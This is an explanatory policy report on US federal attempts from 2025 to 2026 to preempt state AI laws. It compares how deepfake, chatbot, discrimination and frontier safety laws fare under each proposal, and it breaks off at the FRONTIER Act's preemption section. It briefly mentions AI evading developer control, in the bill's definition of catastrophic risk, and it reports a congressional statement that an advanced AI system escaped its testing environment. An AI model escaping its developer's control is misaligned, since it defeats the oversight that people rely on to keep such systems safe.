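# Which AI harms survive federal preemption fights, and why catastrophic risk rules are politically exposed

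## Preemption, its exceptions, and two kinds of harm

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no broad AI law, but at least 40 states have passed more than 149 key laws on AI and its risks since 2019, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to preempt such laws, meaning to override them with federal law.

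Most of the federal proposals would preempt some kinds of state law and spare others, such as laws that protect children. Debate over which laws to spare tends to divide AI harms into injuries that particular people have already suffered and disasters that may happen. Rules against disasters may be the easiest to give up in negotiations, but this hypothesis needs testing, partly because the two categories hide several differences that may matter more. The effect of a preemption clause also depends heavily on its exact wording.

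### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and judges must apply it over any conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), divides the case law into express and implied preemption.

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, rules out any state law "related to" what airlines charge, where they fly or what services they offer. The Supreme Court held that this clause barred a state from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertise fares. But state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing stayed in force, as Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI.

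Preemption is implied when Congress has not stated it but a court infers it from the structure and purpose of the federal scheme. Sometimes federal rules cover a whole field, with nuclear safety as the standard example, and states cannot regulate there even with rules that agree with the federal ones. In other cases, state law conflicts with federal law. Federal law requires makers of generic drugs to use the same label as the brand-name drug, so the Court threw out state lawsuits that faulted them for not adding warnings, because no company could have obeyed both laws. A similar suit against a brand-name maker went ahead because brand-name makers can strengthen their labels on their own.

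Small differences in wording can decide which state laws survive. FOSI, a children's online safety group, warns in *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* that a clause covering every state law that "relates to" a subject could preempt far more than one covering only laws that conflict with federal rules. The Supreme Court reads "related to" broadly, though it spares state laws whose effect on the subject is remote. It reads "covering", in the railroad safety statute, more narrowly. After a collision at a crossing, according to Adkins and colleagues, the Court blocked the claim that the train was going too fast, because federal speed limits covered that subject, but allowed the claim about inadequate warning devices.

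### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. Federal waste law, for example, expressly lets states impose stricter requirements, including on where a waste site may go.

A federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules. The leading case, *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), concerned a car without a driver's airbag. The Department of Transportation had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraint systems, to hold down costs and let the public get used to airbags gradually. The plaintiffs argued that leaving out the airbag was negligent design under state law. The Court held that federal law preempted the claim because a state duty to install airbags would have removed the choice the federal rule was meant to give carmakers.

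In the AI debate, a moratorium is a fixed-term ban on making or enforcing state AI laws. The version the House passed in May 2025 would have lasted ten years and covered almost any state rule on AI. Bullock stresses that it would have put nothing in their place. Congress had deregulated by preemption before, as with the airlines, but in narrow areas it already understood well.

The Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies but not give orders to state legislatures, and "no State shall enforce" sounds like an order. The Court resolves this problem by reading the airline clause as giving airlines a right to operate free of state rules on those subjects. A moratorium on AI laws would presumably need the same reading.

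### Exceptions and generally applicable laws

An exception, also called a "carve-out" or "savings clause", is a clause that protects named kinds of state law from preemption. When Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1959, it left states free to regulate nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". California later prohibited new nuclear plants until there was a finding that the spent fuel had somewhere to go. The Supreme Court upheld that law, partly because the state was concerned with the economics of nuclear power, which the exception let it regulate.

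Exceptions do not always hold in court. The car safety statute in *Geier* also had one, under which meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common law liability. The Court agreed that this clause kept the lawsuit outside the statute's express preemption, but still found the suit impliedly preempted. An exception in an AI bill is therefore good evidence of what its drafters wanted to spare, but somewhat weaker evidence of what would survive a court challenge.

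The most common exception is for generally applicable laws, which cover AI along with everything else. A ban on deceptive trade practices, for example, applies to a chatbot company just as it does to a furniture shop. Courts sometimes let such laws stand even without an express exception. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), the Supreme Court let state antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines, even though federal law occupied the field of interstate gas wholesaling, because the antitrust law applied to all businesses.

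This exception for general laws probably protects against some harms more than others. Fraud, discrimination and injuries from defective products were all unlawful long before AI, so a state that loses its AI statutes can still act against them. But no general law requires a company to publish a plan for keeping its models from helping to build a biological weapon. Frontier safety rules, which impose such duties on developers of the most capable models, exist almost entirely as AI-specific law, so the exception does very little to preserve them.

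### What an executive order can do

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains why the order "does not, and could not" preempt any of them. An executive order is the President's instruction to the officials under him. The power to displace state law lies with Congress, and federal agencies can sometimes do so by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. The law firm Steptoe reads the order the same way, and the Brennan Center adds that it gives the Justice Department no new legal powers, such as a new right to sue.

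An order can direct officials to use existing federal powers against state laws. This one told them to look for grounds to challenge those laws in court, find federal grants they could withhold, and draft a bill for Congress. Bullock thinks the threat to grants could change what states do the most, since smaller states with tight budgets can't easily turn the money down.

A state AI law can face strong pressure even without preemption, as Colorado's did. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the state's AI Act, a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Justice Department then moved to join the case, and days later the court granted a joint motion to pause enforcement. No judge had ruled against the law, and it remained in place until the state legislature replaced it.

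### Four properties of a harm

A leaked draft of the December order dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk, a phrase that the White House dropped from the final text. "Speculative" sounds like a point about timing. In practice the contrast between real and speculative harms runs together four separate properties:

- whether anyone can name the victim. An identifiable victim is a particular person known to have suffered the harm; a statistical victim is an expected casualty whom nobody can name.
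- whether the harm has already happened.
- whether anyone can trace it to a product.
- whether an organised group speaks for the people harmed.

Five AI harms that often come up in the preemption debate score differently on these criteria. The entries below are judgements, and a few are debatable.

| Harm | Nameable victim? | Already happened? | Traceable to a product? | Organised voice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
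| Deepfakes of real people | Yes, the person shown | Yes | Sometimes; fakes circulate without their maker's name | Yes: performers, record companies |
| Chatbot harm to minors | Yes | Yes | Usually, through chat logs, though causation is open to dispute | Yes: parents, child safety groups |
| Biased hiring software | Rarely | Yes | With the employer's records, seldom without them | Yes: civil rights groups |
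| Job loss | Some of those laid off; hardly ever those never hired | In part; the extent is disputed | Rarely | Partly: unions, for their members |
| Catastrophic risk | No | No | Not before an incident | Safety advocates, but no group of victims |

Chatbot harm to minors comes close to having all four, and it clearly matters politically. Bullock observes that Republican-led preemption efforts have typically made some concession to child safety advocates. When the December order came out, David Sacks, then the President's AI adviser, told reporters, "Kid safety, we're going to protect," according to LAist.

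Biased hiring software is the most instructive row because the harm is happening now, yet its individual victims can't be identified. Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of applicants from one group and 20% of equally qualified applicants from another, with 1,000 people in each. The tool rejects 800 people in the second group, when equal treatment would have meant rejecting 700. About a hundred people have lost an interview to bias, but none of the 800 can tell from their rejection whether they are among them. Someone with the employer's records could find the difference between the two rates, but that wouldn't show which applicants were rejected because of bias.

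A state AI law isn't safe from preemption efforts just because it addresses a harm that is already happening. Algorithmic discrimination is such a harm, yet a paper from the Colorado General Assembly notes that the December order singled out Colorado for its "law banning 'algorithmic discrimination'" and no longer mentioned catastrophic risk.

A disclosure rule can also change these properties. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in their legal notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved. This gives some laid-off workers a cause they can point to, but it doesn't help people who were never hired because software now does the work.

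### What counts as a catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" has a fairly precise meaning in frontier AI bills, though the thresholds vary by text. The most developed federal version is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that pairs federal duties on frontier developers with preemption of the matching state laws. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. (The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, shortens the first figure to "50+".) The damage must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

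1. gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
2. acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is otherwise public in much the same form and from lawful federal government activity, as well as harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

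The definition requires a "single incident," so sixty deaths of chatbot users in sixty separate cases would not meet it, and neither would hiring bias or job loss on any scale. The bill's catastrophic risk is sudden and concentrated, and someone must be able to connect it to a particular model. People would know who the victims were within days of such an event, but a rule could prevent it only if adopted beforehand, when no one can tell who the victims would be.

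### Four state laws as test cases

Four state laws cover most of this range, and checking them against a federal text is a quick way to find out which state rules it would leave in place.

- Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects a person's voice and likeness against unauthorised imitation, including by AI.
- California's SB 243 places duties on the operators of companion chatbots, which are programs built to keep up a personal relationship with the user, and adds protections for minors.
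- Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205) set out to prevent algorithmic discrimination in what EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes as important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. It never took effect, and the narrower law that replaces it on January 1, 2027 drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The original is still the right test, because it was the law that federal officials had in their sights.
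- California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors name it among the laws that their preemption clause is meant to reach.

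## Attempts to block state AI laws, May 2025 to March 2026

Congress refused twice in 2025 to preempt state AI laws, first in a budget bill and then in a defence bill. President Trump responded with an executive order, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to try again. The list of state laws the drafters offered to spare changed with almost every attempt, but it never included frontier safety rules. From June 2025 it usually included child safety laws, though the exemption was often weaker than the sponsors advertised.

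### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that contained much of Trump's domestic agenda and a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the moratorium also covered state regulation of automated decision-making systems and would have halted more than 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures. It exempted generally applicable laws.

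That exception did not depend on the harm a law addressed, so the first text would have blocked a law on chatbots that talk to children as well as a law on frontier models. Harms with known victims therefore had an advantage only where an older general law already covered them.

The Senate version kept the ban at ten years but made it a condition of federal funding. A state would have had to accept the ban to get a share of $500 million in new money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for high-speed internet connections. The ban probably took this form because Senate rules exclude provisions that don't affect spending or revenue from budget bills, which can pass with a simple majority.

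It was unclear how freely a state could have refused. According to Goodwin, after revisions, only the new $500 million depended on compliance. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could withhold a state's broadband funding until the state accepted both the new money and the moratorium. If she was right, the condition would have come close to a national ban.

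### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was among the moratorium's leading Republican opponents. At the end of June she reached a deal with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, that cut the pause to five years and rewrote the exception. In a statement that Axios reported, she said the new text would exempt state laws that protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

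The exception covered any "generally applicable law or regulation", and gave these examples:

- unfair or deceptive business conduct;
- "child online safety";
- images of the sexual abuse of children;
- the right of publicity, meaning a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity;
- "protection of a person's name, image, voice, or likeness".

After the examples, the drafters added "a body of common law" and then a qualification. The law had to be one that "may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, so as to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of the law. Goodwin and the critics read this burden test as a limit on the whole exception, though grammatically it might apply only to the common law, which comes directly before it.

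Opponents mainly argued that the test would defeat the laws Blackburn wanted to save. A coalition of more than 130 organisations, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, pointed out that states had passed many recent child safety laws in response to algorithms and AI, and that such laws "burden AI systems by design". A company could therefore concede that a law protects children and still argue that the burden is undue, and the coalition believed the state would have to prove otherwise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought that even Tennessee's ELVIS Act could fail the test.

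Cantwell also objected to the words "generally applicable". Some states have restricted automatic telephone dialling for decades. Their laws treat telemarketers who use dialling machines differently from those who dial by hand, so in her view they aren't generally applicable, and a dialling machine could count as an automated decision system. She made the same point about laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, since those apply only to AI. She also expected social media companies to use the burden test against the lawsuits that states, school districts and parents had already brought over harm to children.

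The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, defended the text in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. Its analyst wrote that the new words "clarified what was already true", that the moratorium did not touch generally applicable law, and added a few examples for reassurance. On this reading, the burden test would not undo the exception for such laws. The analyst instead expected states to stretch the exception and regulate AI "without calling it such".

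Congress never enacted the phrase, so nobody can know how courts would have read it, and R Street may well have been right about older general laws. But its defence supports much of the critics' case. If the list only illustrates which laws count as generally applicable, the exception wouldn't cover a statute written for companion chatbots, however much that statute did for children. Although Blackburn had described the exception in terms of the people it protected, the text defined it by the form of the law.

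### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She explained on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass its own bills on online privacy and digital likenesses, while the states had passed theirs (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). Blackburn then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025.

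Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests. Cruz, who had brought the moratorium to the Senate, voted to remove it, while telling colleagues that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and blaming "outside interests" for its failure. Once the deal had collapsed, its supporters had little reason to vote for it. The vote is better evidence that a moratorium could not pass without a convincing exception for children and artists.

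Catastrophic risk had little to do with the campaign against the moratorium, at least in public. Cantwell's staff collected statements from thirteen opponents, including the large coalition. The statements covered children, musicians, dockworkers, robocalls and self-driving cars, but not catastrophic risk. Cantwell's own long list of threatened laws didn't include a frontier safety law either. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because no state had enacted such a law yet, and campaigners naturally defend existing laws. Still, the coalition that beat the moratorium formed around other harms.

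### The defence bill

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, said they were looking to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports that Trump backed the plan on social media, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and telling Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill".

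The leaders had not released any text when Quinlan wrote, so it is unclear which harms states could still have regulated. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the idea "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology noted that the leaders were pressing ahead despite opposition from the same groups as in the summer, including state legislators, child safety groups and civil rights organisations. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, but by then the White House had drafted an executive order.

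### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. Most of the text gives instructions to federal agencies. According to the version in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws at odds with federal policy.
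- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. A separate notice, due on the same day, would make states with such laws ineligible for part of their remaining broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".
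- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its deadline depended on when Commerce published the evaluation.

At a minimum, Commerce had to identify laws that make models alter truthful outputs, which was Trump's complaint about Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It also had to identify laws that may force companies to "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the Constitution. Although the signed order doesn't mention catastrophic risk, this second category gave Commerce a reason to look at frontier safety laws such as SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure and incident reporting.

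Section 8 contains the exceptions. It instructed two White House advisers to write a legislative recommendation for Congress, which "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" four subjects:

1. "child safety protections";
2. "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from generally applicable permitting reforms;
3. "State government procurement and use of AI";
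4. "other topics as shall be determined".

These terms were better for children than those offered in June, because "state AI laws" plainly includes laws written for AI and section 8 has no burden test. But the exceptions limit only what the recommendation can propose. Section 8 does not stop the task force from challenging a child safety law, or Commerce from calling one onerous.

### Two proposals in March 2026

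On March 18, 2026, Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, about 300 pages long. It would preempt state laws that conflict with its provisions, according to a review of the preemption efforts that Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). That is much narrower than a moratorium, since state laws on subjects the act doesn't address would normally survive.

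Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* notes that Blackburn's draft also contained reporting requirements for frontier developers. The draft was the only text from this period that would itself have imposed federal duties on those companies. Blackburn had become known in this fight for defending children and musicians, so a legislator can evidently care about both known victims and catastrophic risk.

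Two days later the White House published its recommendation, the four-page White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", and lists what Congress should leave alone:

- "laws of general applicability", including laws to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers;
- zoning laws that decide where AI infrastructure goes;
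- rules on a state's own use of AI.

The framework's exception for child protection laws is narrower than the one in the December order. Its section on children asks Congress not to preempt "generally applicable laws protecting children", and gives bans on child sexual abuse material as the example. In *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (National Law Review, 2026), published the same day as the framework, the law firm Nelson Mullins describes the exceptions as broad and writes that the White House "deliberately preserves state authority" over child safety. The wording doesn't support that for laws written specifically for AI, because both passages on child protection laws limit the exception to generally applicable laws. Section 8 of the order did not contain that limit.

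Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, argued in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (2026) that under the framework a state could still punish people who share abuse images, but could not require a developer to check before release that the training data contained none. He compared this to letting families sue after a plane crash while forbidding anyone to test the planes.

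The White House did ask Congress to require that AI services minors are likely to use have some form of age check and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Carson thought these measures weak, partly because the framework also warns Congress against "open-ended liability". But they would still impose duties on companies, and the framework proposes no such duties for catastrophic risk.

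The White House mentions frontier models once in its recommendations to Congress, in a section about communities and small businesses. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies "possess sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and plan for any national security concerns, including by consulting developers. The recommendations would not require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents or submit to audits. The White House also asks Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

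The framework would meanwhile eliminate state rules on frontier AI. Under it, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". The framework also calls on Congress to stop states from penalising developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. Developers would then face no state liability if someone else used their model to build a weapon, which is one of the central catastrophic scenarios.

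Transformer notes that, besides catastrophic risk, the White House left out algorithmic discrimination and large-scale job loss, although discrimination is already happening and job loss may be. It attributes this to partisanship, saying the White House picked the issues that matter most to Republican voters, such as child safety and data centres, and left out those associated with Democrats or AI safety groups. That account explains the omissions at least as well as a distinction between present and future harms does.

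### What the task force and the Commerce review did

The Justice Department set up its litigation task force on time, on January 9, 2026, but Commerce and the FTC missed their deadlines. As of June 22, according to the Washington Legal Foundation post, Commerce had published neither its evaluation of state laws nor the broadband notice, and the FTC had not issued its statement. The FCC's deadline had not yet started to run.

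Commerce did not say which laws it would name, leaving others to guess. S&P Global Market Intelligence reports that two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, wrote to Lutnick in February asking him to include Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law. In their letter, from Evans's office, they write that general laws "already protect consumers from many AI risks". But those laws do little about the risks the RAISE Act addresses. The law firm Baker Botts wrote in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that SB 53 could also be on the list, along with state laws on deepfakes and chatbot disclosures.

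The department first went to court over algorithmic discrimination. On April 24, it moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, which ended in a pause on enforcement. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. It said the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups but exempted discrimination meant to advance "diversity". One of its officials described such laws as forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

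The Washington Legal Foundation post counts this as the task force's first win, but *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the department's press statement didn't mention the task force and that its complaint made no argument about effects on other states. The equal protection claim against Colorado can't easily be reused against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. A challenge to a frontier law would need another theory, perhaps that mandatory disclosure violates free speech.

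*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, July 2026) describes a new administration proposal that singled out Colorado even after its legislature had repealed the law.

The department's involvement in Minnesota is harder to reconcile with the idea that a law is safer when the harm it targets has known victims. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudification", the use of AI to turn pictures of people into nude or sexual images. Few AI harms have victims who are easier to identify, or a product that is easier to blame. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives the legislature's combined vote as 197 to 1 and cites an estimate that xAI's Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

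xAI sued in July, and in August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting its challenge. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, the department cited Trump's executive orders and warned against "excessive measures" by states. It objected that Minnesota's law, unlike federal law, could punish a company that didn't know about an image, or cover an image that an adult had made of themselves.

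The department was gentler here than in Colorado. It did not join the case as a party, took no position on whether the judge should block the law, and said it shared Minnesota's aim. A sympathetic victim seems to have softened the federal response without preventing it. On September 4 the trial judge refused to block the law, but on October 2 an appeals court temporarily blocked it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

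Neither case concerned a frontier safety law, and states have kept working on such laws. Six months after the order, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, found legislators examining what developers must do to prevent an AI-caused catastrophe, how chatbots treat children, and how employers use AI. They had retreated from broader bills, including ones that held developers accountable for bias. Levy attributes that retreat to governors who thought the bills were too hard on the industry. So up to mid-2026, the biggest setbacks had been to rules against discrimination, a harm that is already happening.

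### The four test laws under each text

The table applies each text to the four test laws. Both California laws date from the autumn of 2025, so the first two rows show what a moratorium would have done to them if it had been in force. The Senate's ten-year version would have had the same effect as the House's, but only in states that accepted the money. The executive order preempts nothing, so its row shows which laws section 8 kept out of the White House's recommendation. In that row, "falls" means the advisers were free to propose preempting the law. The defence bill has no row because its sponsors had released no text.

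The ELVIS Act is hard to classify under each of these preemption attempts. It covers imitation by any means, so it looks generally applicable, but Tennessee passed it with AI in mind.

| Text | ELVIS Act (voice and likeness) | SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Colorado AI Act (discrimination) | SB 53 (frontier safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, May 2025 | Unclear: turns on whether it is "generally applicable" | Falls: written for AI | Falls: written for AI | Falls: written for AI |
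| Blackburn–Cruz, June 2025 | Unclear: "voice, or likeness" is listed, but the burden test may defeat it | Unclear: "child online safety" is listed, but only as a kind of generally applicable law | Falls: written for AI, and discrimination is not listed | Falls: written for AI, and no listed subject fits |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Unclear: only "other topics" could cover it | Survives, at least for minors: "child safety protections" | Falls: no exception fits, and section 1 criticises it by name | Falls: no exception fits |
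| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Unclear: survives unless it conflicts with the federal act | Unclear: same conflict test | Unclear: same conflict test | Unclear: same test, with a higher risk of conflict because the draft has its own frontier reporting duties |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Unclear: may count as a law "of general applicability", but the White House also suggests a federal law on digital replicas | Probably falls: only "generally applicable laws protecting children" are safe | Probably falls: written for AI, with duties on developers | Falls: states may not "regulate AI development" |

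## Offers to trade state frontier laws for federal ones, June to December 2026

Until June 2026, most federal proposals would have removed state frontier safety laws and put nothing in their place. Then a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override those laws but impose similar duties nationally. They followed it in July with a bill that would preempt much less state law, removing the frontier safety laws but leaving almost everything else alone. Meanwhile, the White House and a group of senators were working on a different trade, in which child safety played a larger part. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

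### The Great American AI Act

In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act with two more members of each party. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan wanted more oversight of AI companies. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it".

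Most of the new duties would fall on large frontier developers, which the draft defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes them, these companies would have to:

- publish a frontier AI framework, meaning a plan for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and for managing that risk;
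- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger;
- hire a federally licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organisation, to check twice a year whether the company is complying and whether its plan is good enough.

Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models, would license the auditors and receive the reports. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently gets $15 million. State attorneys general could request the reports and bring their own lawsuits against companies.

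In return, for three years states could not keep or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI. Generally applicable laws and common law claims, such as product liability, would also survive.

The line between development and deployment is hard to draw. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that requires changes to how a model is trained, tested or designed before release is less certain to. If a state required companion chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line, one company might comply by adding a filter to its product and another by retraining its model. The same legal duty would then look like a rule on deployment for the first company and a rule on development for the second.

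Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" three frontier safety laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the Illinois legislature had passed in May. It said the draft would "preempt" two other California laws, AB 2013 and part of SB 942. Roll Call points out that the draft itself makes no such distinction. The states would lose all of these laws in the same way, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected the frontier laws to be the most affected. The word "federalize" may have obscured this. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, for example, reported that the draft "would not override" state frontier laws.

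Still, the two groups would fare differently in practice. Companies covered by SB 53 would have federal duties much like their old ones. AB 2013 requires developers of all sizes to publish summaries of their training data, but the draft would impose no equivalent duty on smaller developers. SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video, and the draft would replace that requirement with voluntary standards. In this draft, the frontier laws got better terms than a law aimed at deepfakes, a harm that is already happening.

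Like the preemption, the auditing section of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) expires after three years unless Congress renews it. Roll Call reports the same limit on CAISI's authorities. If Congress did nothing, states would get their power back just as federal auditing ended. They might have to pass their laws again, since the draft barred them from "continuing in effect" any law it covered.

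The preemption clause quickly drew opposition. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The opposition was bipartisan, with 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans signing the letter. Some safety advocates also objected. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but disliked what it called an "aggressive auditing regime".

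### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after the draft. They dropped the draft's sections on education, the workforce and cybersecurity, and rewrote its frontier rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) includes a statement from one of the six, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, noting that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

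The bill has three tiers of duties, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or started to | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
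| Very large frontier developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own plan. The licensed organisation has the harder job of deciding whether the plan and the company's safety work in general are adequate. Under the U.S. House text, mitigation is adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each.

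A model could therefore pass despite a substantial risk of disaster if its expected benefits were large enough. The bill sets no method for weighing a medical breakthrough against a small chance of a pandemic. Each verification organisation would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence. If a catastrophe followed, people could sue the organisation only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

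The bill also adds a power that SB 53 doesn't give California. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including a model that a company is using only internally. The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time.
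2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lasts no more than 45 days in the ordinary case.
3. To go further, the Secretary must publish a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

Courts could not block a provisional order before the final order was issued, except on constitutional claims. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

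This section would also benefit companies, because no federal official, including the President, could use any other authority to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

For the ordinary duties, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could again sue. Trahan's office had argued in June that shared enforcement would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The July text would only partly prevent that. If the U.S. Attorney General sued a company first, states could not sue it over the same violations while that case was pending, and if a state sued first, a federal suit would pause the state's case. States must also opt in under regulations that the responsible official "may" write, so an administration that disliked state enforcement could probably slow it by not writing them.

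### What section 9 takes from the states

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

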